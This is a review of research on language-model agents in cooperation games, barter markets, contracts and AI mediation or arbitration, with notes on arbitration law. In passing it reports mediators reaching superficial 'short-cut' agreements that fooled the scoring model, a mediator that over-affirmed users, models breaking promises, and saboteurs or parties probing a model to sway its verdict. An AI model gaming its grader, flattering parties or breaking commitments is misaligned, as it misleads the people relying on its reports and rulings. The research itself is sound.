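The theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation, since unconditional defection by everyone is still an equilibrium under each arrangement. Tewolde and colleagues add that a third party who only recommends actions can't solve these games, because defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the third party recommends. This objection applies when the parties know the game and are tempted to defect. It is weaker when they disagree over an unclear term or hide information, because some settlement may then suit both.

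### What the models earned

On the scale below, 0 is what players get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate. The two right-hand columns show Tewolde and colleagues' averages, and the other figures are their results for each game, converted to the same scale.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods game | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
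| **No arrangement** | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Reputation, detailed history** | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.23 | not calculated |
| **Reputation, simple history** | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.32 | not calculated |
| **Repeated play** | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Mediation** | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

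On average, mediation did better than repeated play, in which fixed partners could retaliate against each other. But repeated play did almost as well as mediation in the prisoner's dilemma and better in the trust game, which most resembles an ordinary sale. The mediator therefore added little in that game for two agents that expect to keep trading.

Nearly all of the lead that contracts have over mediation comes from the public goods game. A single player that does not delegate can stop the mediator from cooperating on behalf of the others, and a larger group is more likely to include such a player. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate. If players are drawn at random from the six models, 56% of pairs and 70% of groups of three include at least one of these two.

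Reputation did worst, although it gives agents a way to punish defectors. Under reputation, the models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. An agent gains little from a good record if others don't reward it. Giving the models more information about partners' past dealings made results slightly worse, contrary to what one might expect from the theorem.

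### Models that would not delegate

Under mediation, GPT-4o averaged 0.24 and Qwen 0.58, while the other four models averaged between 0.76 and 0.87. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best choice, then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". The other models defected when nothing restrained them, but GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in three of the four games. This hurts it under mediation, because it gets nothing if it cooperates on its own while its partner delegates to a mediator that defects for a lone client. Claude averaged 2.08 in the mediated prisoner's dilemma, which is possible only if some of its partners cooperated without protection.

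Poorly designed mediators also hurt results. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made joint delegation an equilibrium. The rate was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games, where GPT-4o's proposals were among those likely to fail. Voting limited the damage except, again, in the public goods game. A group needs only one good mediator, and in the other games at least one proposal usually had every player's approval.

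Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which users switch to models that earn more. All six models start with equal shares. At each of 1,000 steps, the rule is

new share ∝ old share × exp(0.1 × payoff).

With the average payoffs from the mediated prisoner's dilemma, Claude's share would grow by about 8% a step relative to GPT-4o's. As models that don't delegate to the mediator disappear, the remaining models meet partners that do delegate, and the average payoff rises to nearly 1. Without any arrangement, selection removes the models that sometimes cooperate, so the average payoff falls from 0.07 to 0.02.

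No model learned anything in this simulation. It shows that capable models have no reason to abandon the mediator once they mostly meet one another, but not that a mediator would achieve full cooperation in an open market, where firms may keep using an old model for years. The average without selection, 0.70, is a better guide to such a market, though newer models may delegate more reliably than GPT-4o did.

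### A market with defectors

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested mediation in a busier setting and included two kinds of sanction that Tewolde and colleagues left out. Eighteen agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, bartered three goods for 200 rounds. Each agent could produce only one good. Its payoff fell by 1 for every unit it produced and rose by 3 for every unit it consumed of the other two goods. An agent that produced two units, swapped them for one unit of each of the other goods, and consumed those therefore gained 4 overall. Stocks shrank by a fifth each round, so hoarding was wasteful.

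An agent that received an offer could accept it, refuse it, or defect by taking the goods and sending nothing back. Each agent could trade only with a limited set of neighbours and could see its own record with each. Agents were instructed to pursue only their own utility. They could send private and public messages in all eight conditions.

For the first 50 rounds, the market held only these 18 agents. Ng and Shen then added programs that always defect: four in round 51, four more in round 101 and eight more in round 151. By the end, these programs made up 16 of the 34 traders.

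| Condition | What it added to talk | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mediation** | Agents can delegate a trade to a neutral program | 359 | 407 | 1556 |
| **Network rewiring** | Agents can drop partners and seek new ones | 339 | 336 | 1352 |
| **Governance** | A program warns, fines and then suspends offenders | 318 | 319 | 1288 |
| **Talk only** | Nothing | 318 | 283 | 1209 |
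| **Contracts** | Agents can sign a deal with a penalty of 6 for breach | 271 | 287 | 1130 |
| **Reputation** | Everyone sees a score for each agent | 283 | 256 | 1105 |
| **Complaints** | Victims can take a case to an adjudicator | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| **Costly sanctions** | An agent can pay 1 to make another lose 3 | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Each total is the original agents' average utility summed over all the rounds, so 1556 is about 7.8 per agent per round. The total was 29% higher with mediation than with talk alone, and 43% lower with costly sanctions.

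As in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, the agents designed the mediator and voted on it. The mediator could be designed to carry out a trade as proposed, split the difference between unequal quantities, or cancel the trade. The agents then decided for each trade whether to delegate to it. If both sides delegated and the winning design carried out the trade, neither could defect. Ng and Shen also had language model saboteurs try to undermine the mediated market, and the most damaging attempt cut the honest agents' total by 13.3%.

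### When a complaint is worth filing

The complaints condition is the closest of the eight to arbitration. A victim pays a fee of 1 to file a complaint, and an adjudicator checks it against the public record of trades. If the adjudicator finds the other agent guilty, that agent pays 5 and the victim receives 3. If the complaint fails, the victim pays a fine of 2 on top of the fee.

Suppose a successful victim doesn't get its fee back, and let *p* be the chance of success. Filing is worth

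*p*(3 − 1) − (1 − *p*)(1 + 2) = 5*p* − 3,

so it pays only if *p* is above 60%. If the victim does recover the fee, the threshold falls to 50%.

Ng and Shen report that agents rarely took defectors to the adjudicator, which they attribute to the fee and the risk of a fine. But a cheated trader knows it was cheated, and the adjudicator reads a record of what each side delivered, so a truthful complaint should almost always succeed and bring the victim a net gain of 2. If the adjudicator was reliable, the agents were forgoing this gain, perhaps because they gave too much weight to the warning about false complaints.

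The fixed compensation is too small for larger trades. A victim that expected one unit has lost goods worth 3 to it, which the compensation covers except for the fee. A victim that expected three units has lost 9 but receives the same 3. A tribunal that based compensation on the loss would give victims of serious defections a much better reason to file.

The procedure also lacks most of what makes arbitration useful. The two sides don't agree to it beforehand or choose the adjudicator, and they have no terms to argue over because the only question is whether the goods arrived. The poor result is therefore a warning about fees and fines for complaints, but has little bearing on disputes like the one over the word "duplicates".

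### Why the sanctions did badly

Ng and Shen conclude that preventing defection works better than punishing it. Their design favours that conclusion, because the added defectors follow a fixed program and cheat regardless of any fine, so a sanction only leaves the agent that pays to impose it worse off. Only three conditions do better than talk alone, and each can keep a defector from doing harm. Mediation makes defection impossible in a trade that both sides delegate, rewiring lets agents avoid known cheats, and governance can suspend an offender for three rounds.

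But the sanctions and complaints conditions were already behind before any of these defectors arrived. Costly sanctions trailed talk by 129 in the first 50 rounds and by 123 in the last 50, when there were 16 defectors in the market.

This gap is hard to reconcile with the free riding that Ng and Shen blame. If agents left the punishing to others, as Ng and Shen argue, they spent little on sanctions and should have earned about as much as under talk alone. For the direct cost of sanctions to explain the early shortfall, the average agent would have had to spend about 0.65 units every round on punishing other honest agents, since each unit spent destroys 4 in all. Agents who punished that heavily would not be second-order free riding. The complaints market is similarly puzzling, because a procedure that agents seldom used should not have cut earnings by a third in the first 50 rounds.

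The extra options may have made agents more suspicious or distracted them from trading. The gap may also be partly chance, because Ng and Shen ran each condition only once. In one of the runs with saboteurs, the mediated market earned 14% more than it had with the simple defectors, although saboteurs would be expected to lower earnings. Ng and Shen suggest that those saboteurs brought in extra trade, but the result is still a reason not to read much into differences of 10% or 15%. The gap between mediation and costly sanctions is far larger, so chance is less likely to explain it.

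### What the mediator contributed

Mediation's lead over talk grew from 41 in the first 50 rounds to 124 in the last 50. This fits the idea that the mediator protected honest agents from defectors, and is better evidence for it than the ranking alone.

Agents delegated 57.8% of trades in that market and made the rest directly. None of the direct trades ended in defection. Ng and Shen suggest that the option of mediation discouraged cheating even when nobody used it. Agents may instead have traded directly only with partners they already trusted, or the 18 original agents may seldom have cheated anyway. Separating these explanations would require knowing how often those same 18 agents cheated one another in the market with talk alone.

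The number of trades doesn't explain the result. Agents completed 12,563 trades with talk alone, 8,330 with mediation and 2,717 with contracts. The market with the most trades came fourth in utility, although Ng and Shen write that utility rises with volume. Together, the original agents gained about 3.4 units per trade in the mediated market and 1.7 in the market with talk alone. Fewer but better trades could produce this difference, and so could many trades in which a defector kept the goods.

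The mediator also charged nothing and never made a mistake. Mediation's advantage over talk was about 1.3 units per mediated trade. If behaviour stayed the same, charging each side about 0.65 units, less than the fee for a complaint, would eliminate that advantage. In a real market, the mediator would need control of both sides' goods before the exchange, and someone would have to pay for that.

The mediation prompt also called delegation "your strongest tool against defection" and advised agents to delegate when a partner had defected before. A fairer test would give agents equally clear advice about when to file a complaint.

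Even a perfect version of this mediator would leave many disputes unsettled. It guarantees the exchange of goods but doesn't check their quality, because every unit in the market is identical. It would have exchanged the customer list for the $200 and left the argument about near-matches unresolved.

### Contracts that agents negotiate themselves

The two experiments had similar results for mediation but different results for contracts. Contracts ranked first in Tewolde and colleagues' games but below talk alone in the market, probably because they took more work there. In the games, players chose one contract that covered the whole interaction. In the market, agents had to propose, review and sign a new contract for each deal. Of 4,817 contracts, they rejected 723 and let 725 expire. They breached 21% of those that came due, despite the penalty of 6.

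Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, examined how the form of a contract matters. Two copies of the same model each try to cross a board of red and blue squares. Moving onto a square uses up a chip of its colour, but one player starts with red chips and the other with blue. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and one that doesn't scores nothing.

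In the main version, a player can promise to pay for its partner's later move onto a square, but can break the promise when the time comes. Without contracts, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1% of such promises and Qwen3-30B broke 94%, with an average of 32% across six models. The players could instead spend up to eight turns negotiating a contract before the game began. Wyse and colleagues tested three kinds:

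- **Code for squares.** A language model turns the agreement into a list of squares that each player will pay for, and a program makes the transfers.
- **Plain language for squares.** The conversation itself is the contract. A language model acting as judge reads it each time a player moves and decides whether the move is covered.
- **Code for points.** A player that reaches the goal hands over an agreed share of its 20 points.

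| | Joint score, as a share of the maximum | Games in which both reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| **No contract** | 77% | 60% |
| **Code for squares** | 89% | 79% |
| **Plain language for squares** | 75% | 57% |
| **Code for points** | 78% | 62% |

The plain-language contracts did worst on boards where each player needed the other's help. Both players reached the goal in 46% of those games, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with a coded contract for squares. The judge made only three mistakes in the 1,155 moves it approved, so bad rulings were not the obvious cause. The contracts typically covered about 1.3 squares per player, but each player needed help with two, so they still had to make further deals during the game. They proposed about half as many of these deals with a plain-language contract as with a coded one, and when they declined a deal, they usually cited the existing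 contract.

This matters for dispute procedures because an agreement can create problems that even a good judge will miss. The judge's role was to say what the players had agreed, but they had agreed to too little. An ordinary mediator could have pointed out that the deal would leave both players stranded.

Code for squares also kept a sanction. If a player couldn't supply a chip it had promised, its score dropped to zero at once. The partner got nothing from this, so it is a punishment rather than compensation by the definitions above. It is also severe, because a player may run out of chips through bad planning rather than bad faith.

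When players could swap chips immediately and did not have to rely on promises, code for squares raised the joint score only from 81% to 84%. Most of its benefit therefore seems to come from making later promises dependable, as the theory of commitment would predict.

On boards where only one player needed help, code for squares raised the weaker player's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. Both could have gained from a trade. The stronger player could score 70 alone, but would finish with 75 if it gave up one chip, worth 5 points, for 10 of its partner's points. A partner that needed only that chip would finish with 65 instead of nothing. Yet both players beat what they could have scored alone in only 10% of such games with points contracts, and 6% with code for squares. A third party that could find and propose such trades might help more than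 one that only enforces them.

These figures come mostly from one game per board, with each model playing a copy of itself. Two firms would often use different models, and a model that often breaks promises could then hurt one that keeps them.

### Mediators who only recommend

In the experiments with games and markets, the successful mediator acts for its clients, but other researchers have built settings for a mediator that talks. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) describes a system in which language models play the parties to a legal dispute and the mediator. The parties state their claims, and the mediator then identifies the points in dispute, gives a legal basis for each and proposes a solution. The parties may accept the solution, reject it or suggest another, and the talks end when they agree, when they clearly can't, or when they run out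 of rounds.

This is much closer to the argument over the customer list than a prisoner's dilemma is. But the system gives the mediator a prepared set of facts, so it doesn't have to investigate. A mediator that already knows what happened has less need to win the parties' confidence, and winning their confidence was the main source of its value in the model of strong and weak parties. In a harder test, each side would hold back something only it knew, and the mediator would have to draw it out.

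*ProMediate* (2025), a framework for evaluating AI agents that intervene in negotiations among several parties, distinguishes styles of mediation that could lead to different results. A facilitative mediator asks questions and restates each side's position without proposing terms. An evaluative mediator points out weaknesses in each side's case and may predict what a court would do. When talks fail because both sides expect to win, the evaluative style addresses the cause, if the parties believe the prediction.

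Researchers could compare such a mediator with sanctions by giving the same pairs of agents the same disputes under four conditions: direct talks, a mediator that recommends settlements, a power to punish, and the mediator combined with the power to punish. Some of the disputes should come from accidents or unclear terms, because the mediator has little to do in a market where every loss is a deliberate theft. The experiment should also continue after the settlement to see whether the agents carry it out and trade again.

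## Language models in the role of mediator or arbitrator

A neutral third party in the dispute over the customer list would have to understand what each firm wants, choose when to speak, keep confidential what each firm tells it in private, and look for a deal that suits both. To issue a ruling, it would also have to establish what happened and interpret "duplicates" the same way in every similar case. Researchers have tested language models on most of these tasks, though usually on one or two at a time, and often with other models playing the parties.

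### Understanding a quarrel and writing to the parties

In an early test, *Robots in the Middle* (2024), Tan, Westermann and colleagues wrote 50 fictional disputes, each four messages long, over matters such as late parcels, noisy dogs and a laptop warranty. For every dispute, GPT-4o and a human annotator each chose up to three kinds of intervention from a list of 13, such as calming the discussion or suggesting a break, and wrote a message to the parties. Evaluators then compared the results without knowing which came from the model.

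Evaluators rated the model's choice of intervention as better than or equal to the human's in 62% of cases, but they preferred the model's choice in only 22 cases and the human's in 19, and the rest were ties. They preferred the model's written message more clearly, in 60% of cases compared with 16% for the human's. The humans misunderstood the dispute more often than the model did. They also sometimes assigned blame or proposed a very specific solution, which evaluators thought inappropriate for a mediator.

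None of the annotators or evaluators had mediation experience. The test therefore shows that GPT-4o could write a sensible message about a short quarrel, but not whether the message would have helped anyone settle it.

### Choosing when to speak

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CC-MEDIATION*, tested the timing of mediation on 158 simulated conversations between speakers from different countries. A language model wrote both sides of each ten-turn conversation and introduced a clash of values somewhere between the third and eighth turns. Six other models then read each conversation and picked the turn at which a mediator should step in.

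The models were right between 11% and 36% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing among those six turns. Most of them picked an early turn regardless of where the clash occurred. For five of the six models, the turns they picked contained fewer signs of conflict than the other turns. Asking the models to reason step by step made five of them less accurate.

Training largely removed this bias. Lee and colleagues trained three of the smaller models on 1,503 similar conversations and had them decide after every turn whether to speak or stay silent. Their accuracy rose from 11–33% to 92–98%. The training and test conversations came from the same process, so the models may have partly learned to recognise how that process introduces a clash. The six models are also old, and newer ones may not share the bias.

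The models also had trouble choosing what to say. The right reply depended on the speaker's attitude to cultural difference, such as whether they saw it as a threat or hardly noticed it. Lee and colleagues could read this attitude from the internal activations of three models with about 95% accuracy before the models wrote anything. By the end of the reply, accuracy in the final layer had dropped to 83%. When the prompt included definitions of the attitudes and advice on each, accuracy stayed at about 99%, but the replies improved only modestly.

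### Mediating with a real person on one side

Hale and Gratch (2026) tested an AI mediator in live disputes in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*. Each of 164 people played a seller in a dispute with a buyer over a basketball jersey. The buyer claimed to have received the wrong jersey, the seller replied that the buyer had misread the listing, and each had posted a negative review of the other. GPT-4o played every buyer, so each dispute had only one human party.

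The sellers divided 100 points among four issues: the refund, the two reviews and the apologies. They earned a bonus for doing well on the issues they valued most. Some had no mediator, some had another online participant with no training as their mediator, and some had an AI mediator. After every message, a smaller version of GPT-5 rated the need to intervene from 1 to 10. When the rating was above 7, the full GPT-5 wrote to the parties.

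| | Disputes | Ended without agreement | Openings used to suggest a trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI mediator** | 55 | 47.3% | 38% |
| **No mediator** | 59 | 54.2% | not applicable |
| **Novice human mediator** | 50 | 58.0% | 7% |

The differences in failure rates could easily be due to chance. With so few disputes, the results are compatible with an AI mediator either reducing failures by about 25 percentage points compared with no mediator or increasing them by 11.

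The AI mediator suggested far more trades, and in this scenario a trade could raise the two sides' combined score. A full refund was worth 57 points to the buyer, while keeping the money was worth 39 to an average seller. Removing the buyer's review was worth 30 points to that seller, while leaving it up was worth 14 to the buyer. Exchanging the refund for the removal of the review therefore gave the two sides a total of 87 points on these issues, compared with 53 if the seller kept the money and the review stayed up.

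Hale and Gratch expected the AI mediator to do better than the human one when the two sides' priorities differed more. Sellers' points followed this pattern (p = 0.04). The pattern in joint points just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056), and buyers' points showed no clear pattern. This is weak evidence that the AI mediator helped both sides.

Sellers' messages became less negative after the AI mediator spoke, falling from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but did not clearly change after a human mediator spoke. Another language model scored the emotions in the messages. Its scores for anger agreed moderately with people's scores (a correlation of 0.58), but its scores for fear hardly agreed at all (0.03).

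Both kinds of mediator could see how each side had divided its points, which removed much of the difficulty of mediation.

### Drawing out a confidence and keeping it

In a real dispute, a mediator has to learn these priorities from the parties, often in private meetings before the talks. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026), 38 students prepared for a quarrel with two fictional roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests, but no negotiation followed. Twenty students talked with a system built on GPT-4o for eight to ten minutes, and 18 talked with a professional mediator.

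Trust in the mediator rose by about two-thirds of a point on a five-point scale in both groups. The system estimated the students' preferences with an error 36% smaller than the professionals'. One part of the system only estimated preferences, and another conducted the conversation.

The system also agreed with the students too much. It offered some form of affirmation in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% for the professionals. After talking with it, students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before (+0.20 points), whereas those who talked with a professional rated them as less important (−0.36). A party that becomes more attached to its demands before the talks is probably harder to settle with, but other differences between the system and the professionals could also explain the gap.

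Bergen and Kraus then rewrote the prompts so that the model challenged vague answers and asked how likely the other roommates were to accept the student's hopes. The module that checked each message before the student saw it also became stricter. It intervened in 22.2% of messages, whereas it had previously rejected 2.6%. Among 22 new students, affirmation fell to 16.8%. Trust rose by only 0.41 points, too little to rule out chance in a group of that size. The study did not test the two versions at the same time, so the new prompts may not explain the whole difference.

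Neither experiment tested whether a model can keep a secret. Bergen and Kraus's system ends each conversation by writing a report for a human mediator, so at least one other reader sees whatever a party admits. Even a mediator that never repeats a confidence can reveal it through its proposals. Suppose the jersey seller says privately that it cares most about the bad review. A mediator that always proposes the most valuable trade will suggest a refund in exchange for removing the review. A buyer who knows how the mediator chooses its proposals can then infer how much the review matters to the seller and hold out for an apology too. In the theory of confidential mediation, the mediator avoids this by sometimes proposing the same terms to parties in different positions, a safeguard that a model instructed only to find the best trade would lack.

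### Thousands of mediations without people

Simulating the parties allows much larger tests. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* reports over 14,000 mediations run with its AgentMediation system, based on 330 Chinese civil disputes. By default, DeepSeek-V3 played both the parties and the mediator, and also judged the outcome.

| Instruction to the simulated parties | All accept, one party instructed | All accept, every party instructed |
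|---|---|---|
| **No particular strategy** | 82% | 82% |
| **Collaborate** | 93% | 99% |
| **Accommodate the other side** | 88% | 97% |
| **Avoid conflict** | 54% | 37% |
| **Compete** | 29% | 11% |

Parties may accept a settlement that isn't good. When every party had instructions to accommodate the others, 97% of mediations succeeded, but the parties reported slightly less satisfaction than they did without instructions.

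The researchers also rewrote the disputes to emphasise particular causes. Mediation succeeded in 36% of disputes that involved misconduct, 53% of those that involved missing or misunderstood information, and 68% of those partly caused by an outside event such as a natural disaster. This fits the idea that mediation works better when nobody has deliberately done wrong.

The researchers point out that these patterns match established theories in social science. But a model trained on a lot of human writing has probably learned those theories, along with many stories that fit them. So its simulated parties may behave the way people expect disputants to, whether or not real disputants do.

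Legal experts compared 20 simulated mediations with human versions of the same cases and usually saw no difference. Experts had reconstructed the human versions because the records of the actual mediations are confidential. The legal experts preferred the simulated mediator's first proposal in half the cases and the human's in a tenth. On fairness, they preferred the human version in a quarter of cases and the simulation in a tenth. The comparison therefore shows that the simulations look plausible to legal experts, but not that they predict how real mediations end.

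Simulations like these are more realistic for disputes between software agents that trade on behalf of firms, since those parties would also be language models. The table suggests that if a retailer told its agent to compete hard, the chance of a settlement could drop from 82% to 29%, even with a cooperative seller and a competent mediator. However, the simulated parties had no money at stake, and a real firm could change its agent's instructions once the talks began to fail.

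In *ProMediConv*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) compared models as mediators. They collected 972 real cases from Chinese books on mediation, used language models to help rebuild them as conversations, and held back about a tenth for testing. The mediators had up to 20 turns to settle each test case between simulated parties.

With a plain prompt, five general-purpose models resolved between 70% and 85% of the cases, while two models specialised in law resolved only 54% and 62%. One of these two tended to give generic replies that stalled the conversation. A mediator trained on the other cases did best, at 91%. It used a small model to choose a strategy for each turn, such as asking a party to consider the other's position, and a larger one to write the message. When it chose strategies at random, it resolved 68%. Knowing the law evidently matters less than choosing the right approach at the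 right time, at least for persuading simulated parties.

### Ruling on disputed bets

Deciding a case calls for different skills than mediating one. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested language models on disputes from Polymarket, a website where people bet on real-world events. A protocol called UMA settles the bets. After an event, someone proposes the outcome and posts a deposit. The proposal stands unless someone objects within a set period, in which case the question can go to a vote among holders of UMA's cryptocurrency token.

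Some of these disputes closely resemble the argument over the word "duplicates". Traders bet more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders disagreed about whether that was a suit. Token holders voted "No", and some traders who lost complained that a few large holders had too much influence.

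Wen and colleagues gathered 259 disputed markets that had since reached a final outcome. Five models with web search decided each market three times under Polymarket's rules, and the majority answer counted.

| | Agreed with the final outcome | Same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek V3.1** | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| **Qwen Max** | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 88.0% | 95.8% |
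| **GPT-4o** | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| **GPT-4o Search Preview** | 71.4% | 86.1% |

Agreement of nearly 90% is impressive if the models reached their answers independently. The researchers told them to use only information from before the final decision, but did nothing else to stop them from finding the published result. Some of the markets may also have been easy. Wen and colleagues say that a second proposal typically follows the dispute and stands without further objection. The study compares the models with chance, but not with a simple rule such as always accepting the latest proposal.

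The final outcome can also be wrong, so a model can agree with it and still be wrong. In the suit, for example, the better argument might have supported answering "Yes".

A model that gives the same answer every time may still be wrong. Qwen Max disagreed with the final outcome in 28 markets but varied its answer in only 10, so in at least 18 markets it gave the same dissenting answer in all three runs. If those answers were mistakes, running the model again would not have revealed them. The test also does not show whether a model would interpret the same term the same way in two different disputes. Traders need that consistency to rely on earlier rulings.

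An arbitrator must also find the governing rule when it is not in the contract. In the AgentMediation tests, DeepSeek-V3 cited 30% of the legal provisions that human experts identified, and 36% when it had a search tool that returned ten provisions. Llama 3.1 70B improved from 3% to 17% with the tool. This weakness matters less when the dispute depends on the wording of an order that the arbitrator already has.

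### Spotting disputes in advance

A model that could spot problems in an order before anyone signed it might be more useful than one that settles the dispute later. Wen and colleagues gave four models the rules of 549 markets that people later disputed and 549 that no one disputed. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified 57% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It flagged about 34% of the disputed markets and 20% of the others.

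Those rates would be of little practical use. Users disputed only about 0.4% of all the markets in Wen and colleagues' data, so roughly one flagged market in 150 would be disputed.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the wording of the rules does little to predict whether a dispute will follow, and that disputes depend mostly on later events and conflicting reports. Their own results cast some doubt on this. GPT-4o was right only 40% of the time, which is too far below half to be chance in a sample of this size. Reversing all its answers would have given higher accuracy than any other model achieved. The rules of disputed and undisputed markets must therefore differ in some way that GPT-4o misread, perhaps only in subject matter. Polymarket's rules are also written for strangers who will bet money on them, and a hasty order for a list without "duplicates" may contain more obvious gaps.

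### What can tilt a model's judgement

An arbitrator should reach the same decision whichever side files first, but the early-turn bias in Lee and colleagues' tests suggests that a model may not. Tan and colleagues similarly noticed that GPT-4o often chose interventions near the top of the list, though so did the human annotators. A simple check is to run each case twice, with the submissions in opposite orders, and send it to a person if the rulings differ. The Polymarket study did not vary the order of the evidence, so its agreement rates can't be used to estimate how often this check would catch a problem.

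A model may also favour text like its own, and there is a hint of this in Wei and colleagues' results. They picked Qwen2.5-14B to label how willing each party was to settle. As a mediator with a plain prompt, the same model resolved the fewest cases of the five general-purpose models, yet appeared to improve the parties' attitudes the most. If it also labelled the test conversations, favouritism could explain the mismatch. It might equally have improved attitudes gradually and run out of turns before the parties settled. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to relabel the same conversations with an unrelated model.

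**Shared errors** can occur without favouritism. Suppose the data firm's agent reads "duplicates" as identical rows because its model usually does. An arbitrator built on the same model will probably read the word the same way, and the retailer will lose for a reason that has little to do with the order. AgentMediation has the same weakness, since one model both took part in the mediations and scored them. Its scores were compared with the majority view of legal experts using kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa was 0.67 for the risk of a lawsuit, 0.52 for consensus and 0.36 for satisfaction. The experts agreed with one another about satisfaction no better than the model agreed with their majority view. Repeating the main experiments with another model, GLM-4-Plus, gave similar trends.

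Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. In the Polymarket study, the three best models each disagreed with the final outcome about 11% of the time. If those disagreements were independent, the majority of the three would disagree with the outcome only about 3% of the time. If all three models disagreed on the same markets, the majority would still disagree about 11% of the time. Wen and colleagues do not report how much the disagreements overlapped.

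Finally, anyone whose success depends on a model's verdict has a reason to learn what sways it. Wei and colleagues saw this happen unintentionally when their mediators sometimes reached a superficial agreement that left some parties' claims unaddressed, because the model that scored the talks accepted it. They call this "short-cut resolution". To expose it, they measured how far each party's attitude moved between the start and end of the talks, averaged over parties and then over cases. The trained mediator that resolved 91% of cases scored 0.99, while a smaller untrained model with a coaching prompt resolved only 77% but scored 1.09. The mediator's training did not reward changes in attitude, so measuring them did not correct the problem.

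A disputing party could exploit the arbitrator's model. If the data firm knows which model will decide, it can test many versions of its submission on it before filing. Suppose each version has an independent one-in-five chance of winning a case that the firm ought to lose. With ten versions, the chance that at least one wins is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. An arbitration service could make this harder by choosing randomly among several models after both sides have filed, although a submission that sways one model may sway others.

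### A human signature on the award

The best-known commercial service leaves the final decision to a person. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) describes AI Arbitrator, a tool from the American Arbitration Association for low-value construction disputes that need no witnesses. Parties choose whether to use it. The tool assesses the documents and the merits of each side's case and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft for accuracy before issuing the binding decision. The association says the tool can shorten a case from 60–75 days to 30–45 days, and it hopes to extend the tool to consumer and employment disputes.

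The review provides more protection the more closely the arbitrator checks the draft. If one draft in ten is wrong and the arbitrator catches half of those, one award in twenty will still be wrong. Catching more may require the arbitrator to read all the evidence, which would use up some of the time the tool saves. The association's guidance requires arbitrators to exercise independent judgement, check the output against trusted sources and tell the parties which tools they used.

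Arbitrators can also use a chatbot on their own initiative. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the losing party challenged the award, alleging that an arbitrator from the same association had used ChatGPT to decide the dispute and had combined claims without consent. In December 2025 a federal court in California dismissed the challenge for lack of jurisdiction, because it raised no question of federal law and the amount at stake did not meet the $75,000 threshold for hearing it on other grounds. The court therefore never decided whether relying on ChatGPT would invalidate an award. Federal courts could also lack jurisdiction over challenges in other low-value disputes, the kind that AI Arbitrator handles.

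Under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, even a court with jurisdiction generally can't review an arbitrator's reasoning, though it can set aside an award if the arbitrator exceeded their powers, committed misconduct or showed bias. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government that he doubted an invented legal citation would be enough on its own to set aside an award. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, questioned whether courts would enforce an award that no human had approved.

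The law on AI in arbitration has become stricter in Quebec and California. According to Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026), a Quebec court annulled an award in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec* because the arbitrator had improperly delegated the decision to AI. California's new law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI. Arbitrators also may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record without telling the parties and, where practical, letting them comment. Lawyers may not enter confidential information into an AI system accessible to people who have no duty to protect it.

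The American Arbitration Association opposed the bill, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The Daily Journal warned that an earlier text with the same ban on delegation would make AI Arbitrator "virtually unusable". WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026) notes that the law does not define the line between permitted assistance and forbidden delegation. A tool that weighs the evidence and drafts the award for a human to check falls close to that line. Horton also sees a risk that federal law would override a complete ban on AI in arbitration, because states may not interfere with arbitration's fundamental attributes.

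## Dispute procedures for transactions between AI agents

Even an accurate AI arbitrator is of little use unless both sides have agreed to its authority and its decision can transfer the disputed money. Software companies and arbitration providers have begun to write procedures for purchases that agents make without human review. An older design began with mediation.

### A mediator that searches for a plan

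*Dispute Resolution Using Argumentation-Based Mediation* (Trescak, Sierra and colleagues, 2014) describes a mediator program for agents whose talks have stalled. In its example, one agent wants to hang a picture and has a hammer and a screw. The other wants to hang a mirror and has the only nail. Each knows only how to use a hammer and nail for its job, so they can't both succeed. The mediator has a screwdriver and knows that a screw can also hold a mirror.

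In each round, the agents can tell the mediator about their goals, knowledge or possessions, without telling each other. The mediator adds this to what it knows and looks for a plan that achieves both goals. At first the agents state only their goals, and the mediator finds no plan. Once they also list what they own, it finds one. The second agent can hang the mirror with the first agent's screw and the mediator's screwdriver, which frees the nail for the picture.

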